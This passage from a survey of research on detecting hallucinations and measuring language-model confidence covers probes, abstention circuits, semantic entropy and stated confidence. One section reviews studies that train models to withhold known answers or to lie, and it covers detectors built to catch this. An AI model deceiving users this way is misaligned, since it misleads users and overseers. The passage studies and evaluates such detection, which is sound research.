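Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one kind of task often did poorly on another, much as P(IK) did. A probe will use anything that separates right from wrong answers in its training set. If a model does well on questions about film stars and badly on questions about minor politicians, a probe that detects only the topic will get a good AUROC, but it will fail when the topics change.

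Some evidence suggests that probes pick up more than topic. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues looked for a direction for truthfulness in Llama 2 chat models. They used three sources of example statements, some with as few as ten examples, and tested each direction on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. All three performed similarly, and choosing answers with them was more accurate than using the models' output probabilities. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training set, though it doesn't show that the direction would work on every kind of question.

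A probe may also find information that the network never uses. *Representation Engineering*, for example, compared methods of finding directions that track a different concept, how pleasant or unpleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, the standard method for a simple probe, predicted this most accurately. But strengthening or suppressing it had little or no effect on what the model wrote, while some directions from other methods had a strong effect. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a signal controls behaviour.

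Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. The probe helped most when the model showed no preference for the right answer in its own output. The network evidently contained information that could have improved its answers, but ordinary text generation did not use it.

### Familiar names and the default "can't answer"

To test for an effect on behaviour, researchers first need something specific to change. They can find candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large collection, so that each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. *HalluSAE* (2026), for example, uses about 131,000 features and links a few of them to particular kinds of error, such as confusing one entity with another. It also reports that these features are more robust to a change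 of domain than raw activation statistics.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on models including Google's small Gemma 2 2B. They found directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. These directions have a causal effect on abstention. Changing the activations along them could make the model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined.

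Ferrando and colleagues partly traced how this works. When a model answers a question about a film, attention heads in later layers normally move facts about the film to the last token, where the answer begins. The directions disrupted the attention of these heads. The directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model but also affected the chat model, which suggests that pretraining had already produced a mechanism for recognising entities and that post-training adapted it.

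*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers inhibit this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates the "known" features, which suppress "can't answer", and a separate path supplies "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

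They then activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin directly, and Claude claimed that he played chess. This shows that the features causally affect Claude's answers on the prompts they studied. But the paper presents case studies and doesn't measure how often the mechanism determines the answer in ordinary use. The researchers also traced the circuit through a simplified replacement for parts of the network, and they say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

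The circuit may explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Its "known" features had apparently responded to the familiar name and suppressed its default refusal to answer, even though it could not recall any of his papers. The model declined to answer when asked about a less familiar researcher.

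This error is possible because familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to knowing a particular fact about the person. A model that has read a lot about a politician's career may never have seen her birthday. If the mechanism is common, invented answers should be especially frequent for people who are familiar enough to suppress the default but not so famous that the model knows almost everything users ask about them. The explanation does not cover questions without a familiar name, or cases where the model knows the relevant facts but reasons incorrectly.

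### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets. One contains questions with no definitive answer, another pairs questions with passages that may not answer them, and the third contains questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

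Their measure compares two token scores just before the model starts to respond:

Δ = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

Δ is the score of the highest-scoring answering token minus that of the highest-scoring abstaining token. If Δ is zero or more, the model favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

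Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained usable information about which was which. Even so, Δ favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so Nguyen and colleagues could split Δ into a contribution from each. To find the ones that matter, they multiplied each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only these gates, to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open the gates and once with pressure to close them. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure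 to open.

The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the components. Through about the first 80% of the layers, contributions to Δ accumulated in favour of answering, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, Δ then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up an early commitment to answering and correct it late, and that they answer unanswerable questions when the correction is too weak.

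Removing the components complicates this account. As expected, the models answered more without the components that promote abstention, with 17.1% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipping the other way. But removing the components that promote commitment also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions flipping towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining. Removing these components also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

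The way the gates were trained explains the odd result. A gate stays open when its component adds more to Δ on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. The components labelled "commitment-promoting" therefore help the models tell the two kinds of question apart, and without them the models lose much of this ability. The experiment gives good evidence that the circuit affects abstention, but weaker evidence that early commitment overpowers late doubt.

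Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three. This cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The effect resembles moving a cut-off, since one kind of error fell by about as much as the other rose. Even at a factor of 1,000, the models answered a substantial share of the unanswerable questions.

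The researchers got better results by training a small classifier on the components' separate contributions to Δ and using it to decide when to abstain. Accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the share of answerable questions that the model declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier trained on random components outside the circuit reached only 69.4% accuracy. The network thus loses some of the components' information when it adds up their contributions.

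The classifier also improved on Δ by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two datasets it had not seen in training, which suggests that it had not merely learned the topics of its training questions. However, the study covers only questions that are unanswerable as posed, and doesn't test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday. It therefore shows more about recognising defective questions than about recognising missing knowledge.

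### Deception features during hallucination

If a network carries information that an answer is unsupported, it may also represent the answer as a deception. An Astral Codex Ten essay claims that models activate features related to deception while hallucinating, and concludes that "the AI knows what it's doing". The essay doesn't name the study behind this claim. The closest match is a passage about a lie detector in *Representation Engineering*, but the essay may be referring to other work.

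To build the detector, Zou and colleagues took true statements and instructed a model to be honest in one condition and dishonest in the other. They extracted the direction along which the model's activations differed between the two conditions. With this direction, they could tell which instruction the model had received in new examples with over 90% accuracy. The detector scores each token by how far the activations lie towards the dishonest end of the direction, summed over 20 middle layers.

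The claim about hallucination rests on one sentence, where the researchers say they have observed the detector flagging deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements. They don't give the share of hallucinations it flagged or how often it flagged correct answers. Without these figures, the observation can't show that hallucinations in general resemble lies.

The detector also responded to things other than lying. In one test, the model played a student with a D− who could lie about the grade because someone had thrown out the teacher's gradebook. The detector flagged the phrase "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was discussing the consequences of a lie. In another scenario, the model truthfully reported the D−, but its probabilities for the grade were 39.8% for D and 37.3% for C. Zou and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of potential dishonesty,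 but it could equally be described as uncertainty about which grade to write.

The labels on individual features can be just as broad. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features with labels such as "confidentiality and secrecy", "disclosure" and "reveal". Any of these features could be active in a truthful text about a secret.

Zou and colleagues raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 54.0% by steering it towards truthful answers. They took this, together with the accuracy of their truthfulness directions, as evidence that the model had often given answers that conflicted with its own internal concept of truth. That is plausible for common misconceptions, where the training text probably contained both the error and its correction, but much less plausible for a birthday that appeared nowhere in the text,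 because the network had no way to learn the date.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) question whether a difference between a probe's answer and a model's output shows that the model is lying. They distinguish deception from confabulation and from heterogeneity, in which probes do better on some questions and outputs do better on others. They found that in many cases probes did better simply because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. For example, a model's output may give a false statement a 55% probability of being true while a probe gives it 45%. The two answers differ, but neither probability is evidence that the model is hiding the truth.

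Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*. They took questions about cities, films, athletes and songs that a model answered correctly, and trained it to give wrong or evasive answers to some of them. They then checked whether the model still had the knowledge by, for example, rewriting the question in a cipher or placing it in a fictional scenario. These methods recovered about 75% of the suppressed answers, and they kept only those cases. They called these cases deception, defined as having the knowledge without expressing it, and compared them with questions the original model had got wrong.

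A classifier using the model's activations distinguished this kind of deception from hallucination with 81% accuracy. Steering the activations switched the model between correct and deceptive answers in roughly 30% to 50% of cases, but did not produce a comparable change for hallucinations. If hallucinations were suppressed correct answers, steering should have recovered those answers about as often.

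This is good evidence against treating hallucinations as lies about known facts. It is weaker evidence about deception that arises without deliberate training, because Lu and colleagues trained the deceptive behaviour in. Their classifier might also have relied partly on how obscure the entities were, since the hallucinated answers were all to questions the original model had failed.

Results on lie detection suggest further caution. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that asking models to classify their own statements detected lies, including those researchers had trained them to tell, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Probes for truth did worse. In another post, Anthropic cites earlier work in which detectors that worked on one type of lie failed on another. If a detector can't reliably recognise a new kind of lie, its response to a hallucination is weak evidence that the model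 is lying.

The detector might instead be responding to a lack of support for the answer. A model instructed to be dishonest has to write things that conflict with what it has learned, so a direction for dishonesty could partly track this conflict or the uncertainty that comes with it. Such a signal would still be useful for abstention. To distinguish the explanations, one could run the detector on correct answers given with low confidence and on lies about well-known facts. If the low-confidence answers scored as high as the lies, the detector would mostly be measuring uncertainty rather than deception.

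## Confidence estimated from token probabilities and repeated answers

Probes need a network's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. Their customers see only the text and sometimes the token probabilities, so many methods estimate confidence from the output alone.

### Why an answer's probability is a poor measure

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model gave its answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. This works for lettered multiple-choice questions, but in free text, different wordings of the same answer split its probability. A model that is certain the capital of France is Paris may write "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "France's capital is Paris" 25%, so no wording scores above 40%.

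Long answers also score low, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.77 and an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.36. A common remedy is length normalization, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that both answers score 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this remedy but write that it has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a city name in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.3 and every other token has 0.99, the normalized score is still 0.93.

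When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in models that process images as well as text. It mainly used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when a confidence signal ranks answers no better than chance and 1 when it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. On visual mathematics problems, answer probability scored 0.43 when Qwen3-VL 8B answered directly and 0.22 when the prompt told it to reason first. In a version of the model trained to reason, the score was 0.01, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose across the same three conditions, from 64% to 70% to 80%.

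To test the cause, the researchers took 3,900 visual questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The length of the reasoning can't explain the inflated confidence, since longer reasoning tended to go with lower confidence.

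### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues deal with the variety of wordings by measuring how widely repeated answers to one question scatter across different meanings. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The software puts the same question to the model ten times. Only the random choice of tokens differs.
2. **Group.** Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore form one group. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another.
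3. **Compute the entropy.** If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The full version works out each group's share from the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version only counts the answers, so it also works with models that don't reveal probabilities, and it performed about as well. Counting gives these results for three sets of ten answers:

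| Ten answers to one question | Calculation | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
| Ten different birthdays | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The ten different birthdays have an entropy of 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability has a true entropy of 5.90, but ten samples are too few to measure it. The ten identical wrong answers score 0, as ten identical right ones would, so the method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

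Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS G12 protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude from this category errors that a model learned from its training text and repeats consistently.

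Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. They had to reply in one sentence without seeing any source text. The researchers judged the accuracy of a separate answer, sampled with a setting that strongly favours the most probable tokens.

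Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping scored 0.691, P(True) scored 0.698, and a simple probe trained to predict correctness scored 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it requires no training on labelled answers.

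The test included every kind of error, even consistent ones that the method can't detect, so the AUROC of 0.790 understates how well the method finds confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, made up a large share of these models' mistakes.

Longer texts such as biographies need extra steps because they contain many claims, and a second attempt may cover different ones. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage and split them into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to long texts.

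### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the blind spot. They called an error self-consistent if the model's usual answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They compared these errors with ones that varied between samples, testing four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on science and trivia questions.

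| Confidence signal | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The way the researchers selected the errors nearly guaranteed low scores for semantic entropy. Every self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look less certain. The probe results are more informative because the selection did not guarantee low scores for them. They suggest that a network's activations also separate repeated errors from right answers less clearly.

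Tan and colleagues found that on science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature than Farquhar and colleagues, which makes samples more alike, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent might have varied at the higher temperature.

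A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined it with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. *CoE* (2026) applies the same idea to sampling by measuring entropy across several models, which can reveal cases where each model is consistent but the models disagree. Neither approach helps when all the models share a misconception.

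### Newer models and models that reason

Semantic entropy had a much smaller advantage in a later test, *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models, none of them reasoning models. On clear questions with one right answer, semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.589, against 0.580 for the plain probability of the answer. The difference may be small because newer models word their answers more uniformly, which would leave less variation for grouping to remove. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text. No method was best in every setting, but methods that combined several signals generally did well.

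The measure researchers have tested most with reasoning models is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It compared agreement with the numerical confidence the models stated, and both with their average. The table gives the AUROC.

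| Confidence signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With two samples, agreement can take only two values, so many right answers get the same score as wrong ones. Stated confidence breaks some of these ties. This is probably part of the reason that combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight.

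Del and colleagues also found that agreement was a weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. Welch and colleagues found the opposite on visual mathematics problems, where the ratio for agreement rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.77 in the model trained to reason. The results may be compatible because Welch and colleagues compared equal numbers of samples, while Del and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens, and one long chain of reasoning uses as many tokens as several short answers. But on pet breed identification, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, Welch and colleagues found that the ratio for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

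*Know What You Know* (2026) supports estimating confidence from a model's final answers rather than from its reasoning. In two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the entropy of the final answers predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.738, compared with 0.745 and 0.700 for the entropy of the reasoning text.

Semantic entropy is also not a probability, so a score of 0.80 nats can be used to rank an answer against others but not to tell how likely it is to be right. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Conti and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on that combines token probabilities, how much the sampled answers vary, and other evidence into one calibrated probability.

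### Cheaper estimates and other languages

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them adds more. If all ten answers differ, the software has to compare 45 pairs, each in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the model that checks whether one answer implies another with a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In its tests of the original method on Falcon 7B, performance depended on the questions, with an AUROC of 0.665 on general knowledge and 0.831 on life sciences.

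*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) needs repeated sampling only during training. It samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains a linear probe to predict that entropy from the activations of a single run. The training needs no list of correct answers. These probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained to predict correctness, though not as well as methods that use ten times as much computation. *SEReDeEP* (2025) applies them to models that answer from retrieved documents. Semantic entropy is low when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so a probe trained to predict it should miss these errors too.

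Token-based measures don't transfer directly between languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found higher token entropy in languages with little training text. It attributes this to models splitting these languages into more and rarer tokens, which spreads the probabilities more widely at each step. A cut-off chosen for English would therefore flag too many answers in Urdu or Bengali. Even so, the study's detectors lost less performance across languages than the models lost in accuracy. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that uses the model's activations, did almost as well in French as in English but was weakest in Amharic.

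*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used entropy across sampled responses to mark the hallucinated parts of a text. The method needed no extra training and ranked highly in Basque, Italian and Hindi, but it also marked some correct passages.

### Separating missing knowledge from ambiguous questions

A model can give different answers to the same question even when it knows everything it needs. To test this, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it.

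One question was to name either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that gives each correct answer half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, close to the 0.80 in the earlier example. Semantic entropy's rejection ratio was 0.589 on questions with one correct answer and 0.429 on questions with several.

Ambiguous questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They often settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. On a mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the ratio was 0.444. *MAQA* (2024) had earlier found that multiple right answers reduced AUROC much more than ambiguity did, but most questions in its ambiguous set still called for a single answer.

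These failures reflect a general limit. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that agreement-based measures are guaranteed to track gaps in a model's knowledge only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from the question itself.

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) tests whether a model knows an answer by repeating a candidate answer in the prompt and measuring how much this raises that answer's probability. A model that knows the capital of the United Kingdom should still answer "London" after the prompt has suggested "Paris" several times, whereas a model that doesn't know is more likely to copy the suggestion. But a model might stick to a firmly learned misconception just as it would to a fact, so the test can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

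Another approach, which *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes in a review of earlier methods, samples answers to several clarified or reworded versions of a question. One way to use them is to subtract the average entropy within each version from the entropy of all the answers pooled together:

ambiguity = entropy of pooled answers − average entropy within each version

The question "Who won the championship in 2024?" could be about football or basketball. If the model knows both winners, its answers to each version of the question have zero entropy, and the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, all from ambiguity.

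The calculation can fail when the model lacks the answer. Suppose the question is about an unknown person's birthday, and the two versions differ only in wording. If the model generates ten made-up dates for each version and all 20 differ, the pooled entropy is 3.00 nats and the average within versions is 2.30. The difference is again 0.69, although the question is clear. More samples would reduce this error but require more computation.

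*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that answers reflect both what the model knows and what the question means. It estimates ambiguity from a question's plausible interpretations, without generating any answers, and reports better detection of ambiguous questions with much less computation. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* found that information about ambiguity helped every uncertainty measure it tested to predict errors, even on datasets of unambiguous questions.

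## Confidence that models state in words

Asking a model for its confidence is simpler than sampling its answers repeatedly. The model generates its reply, such as "85%" or "almost certain", the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The reply may therefore draw on a confidence signal inside the network, or it may only imitate how people write about being sure.

### How a model arrives at a number

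There is some evidence for both. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence. They changed the activations at single tokens to see how the rating changed.

Steering the activations at the line break right after the answer raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At that point the model has not yet processed the request for a rating. Steering at the colon just before the rating also worked, but only in later layers. Copying the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, although that question and its answer had not changed. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than a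 control. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

Retrieval from the line break is probably only one way the model produces its rating. With a short prompt, blocking this retrieval changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for the control.

The stored signal is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings were no better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

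Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs that models imitate expressions of confidence in their training data. For each answer, they retrieved training texts that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled only the request for a confidence rating. They estimated which set had more influence on the output by comparing loss gradients, which show how training on a text would change the network. In OLMo2 7B, the texts about the subject had more influence 1.42 times as often as the generic texts about confidence. In the larger OLMo2 13B, the ratio was 0.78, so the generic texts had more influence more often.

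Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate expressions of certainty. But its ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the ratio depends mostly on the question and the prompt, and provides little evidence of where the number came from.

Post-training on human ratings may have the same effect as imitation. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, cite an argument that such training rewards an assured tone over evidence. Their own experiment shows that even the meaning of a confidence score can vary. They asked 14 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each response and instructed them to give 0 if they had not offered a factual answer. Depending on the model, 7% to 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Two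 Claude models mostly gave values such as 95 or 98 when they abstained, which may have expressed confidence that abstaining was right.

### Calibration of the stated numbers

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state probabilities such as "61%" with its answers. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that just asking a model for a number can produce a meaningful estimate of its confidence. Xiong and colleagues then found that these numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

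ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter required spatial reasoning, a quarter precise calculation and a quarter recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

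The last column of the table gives the Brier score that someone with the same accuracy would get by stating that accuracy as their confidence in every answer. This column is not in the paper.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
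| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses at 25% confidence. This is a poor baseline for a model that is right 70% of the time, because the Brier score also depends on how evenly the answers split between right and wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored about the same as the constant forecast, Flash-Lite's scored worse, and Claude Opus 4.6's scored clearly better. The volunteer's showed the largest improvement, though one person is weak evidence for comparing models with people.

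Most models did well on calculation and stated about 25% confidence on unknowable questions, though they often got more than a quarter of those right. Mixing easy and unknowable questions makes it easier to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The scores also include refusals, many on copyright grounds, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted as random answers at 25%.

Calibration looked much worse when Şenol and colleagues asked models about invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and values deleted from a document. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When they gave an unqualified answer, the calibration error ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B. In two of the four categories, no unqualified answer could be right, so any confidence above zero counted as error. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model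 can state sensible confidence levels on ordinary questions and still be far too confident on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

### How well the numbers separate right from wrong answers

*ConfidenceBench* does not report AUROC, and calibration does not reliably predict it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions from images and got 53% right. Its token probabilities averaged 97% and its stated confidence averaged 55%, so stated confidence had a far lower calibration error (0.15 against 0.44), but both had an AUROC of about 0.65. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and an internal signal all had calibration errors of around 0.04, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

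Reported AUROCs for stated confidence range from near chance to near perfect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), they were between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence based on token probabilities. Externally relabelling the stated numbers nearly eliminated their calibration error but could not close this gap. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.94 and 0.96 for models from two families, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among three further answers. The test had only 100 trivia questions, and the models got nine and eight wrong respectively, so a few errors could change these figures a great deal.

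Many models state confidence only near the top of the scale. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that four of five models had an average stated confidence of 95% to 99%. Only the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was substantially better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its average stated confidence was 89%, which left more room for confidence to differ between answers.

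A model's stated confidence also depends on how and when it is asked. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted its success on mathematics problems no better than chance before solving them (AUROC 0.50), but its judgements afterwards reached 0.79. The gain was modest for factual recall. This difference makes sense if the model has to work out a mathematical answer before it has anything to assess, whereas a familiar name in a factual question may already indicate whether it can recall the answer.

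For realistic factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual AUROC at 0.70 to 0.85, whatever the confidence signal. A signal that accurate is useful, but the paper estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Training can improve the confidence that models state. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after training, a model stated low confidence in most of its errors.

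### Hedging that nobody asked for

Few users ask a chatbot for a probability, so the only sign of doubt they usually see is unprompted hedging, such as "I think" or "it might be". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this hedging identifies wrong answers.

The study tested five models with published weights: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each ran with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. The 142 factual questions came from existing benchmarks, 78 on general topics and 64 on specialist ones. Each question had a complete version and one without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

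The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis publicly before scoring any responses. One hypothesis was that models still sound sure when they are wrong. The results supported it:

- **Wrong answers:** 75.3% carried no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.
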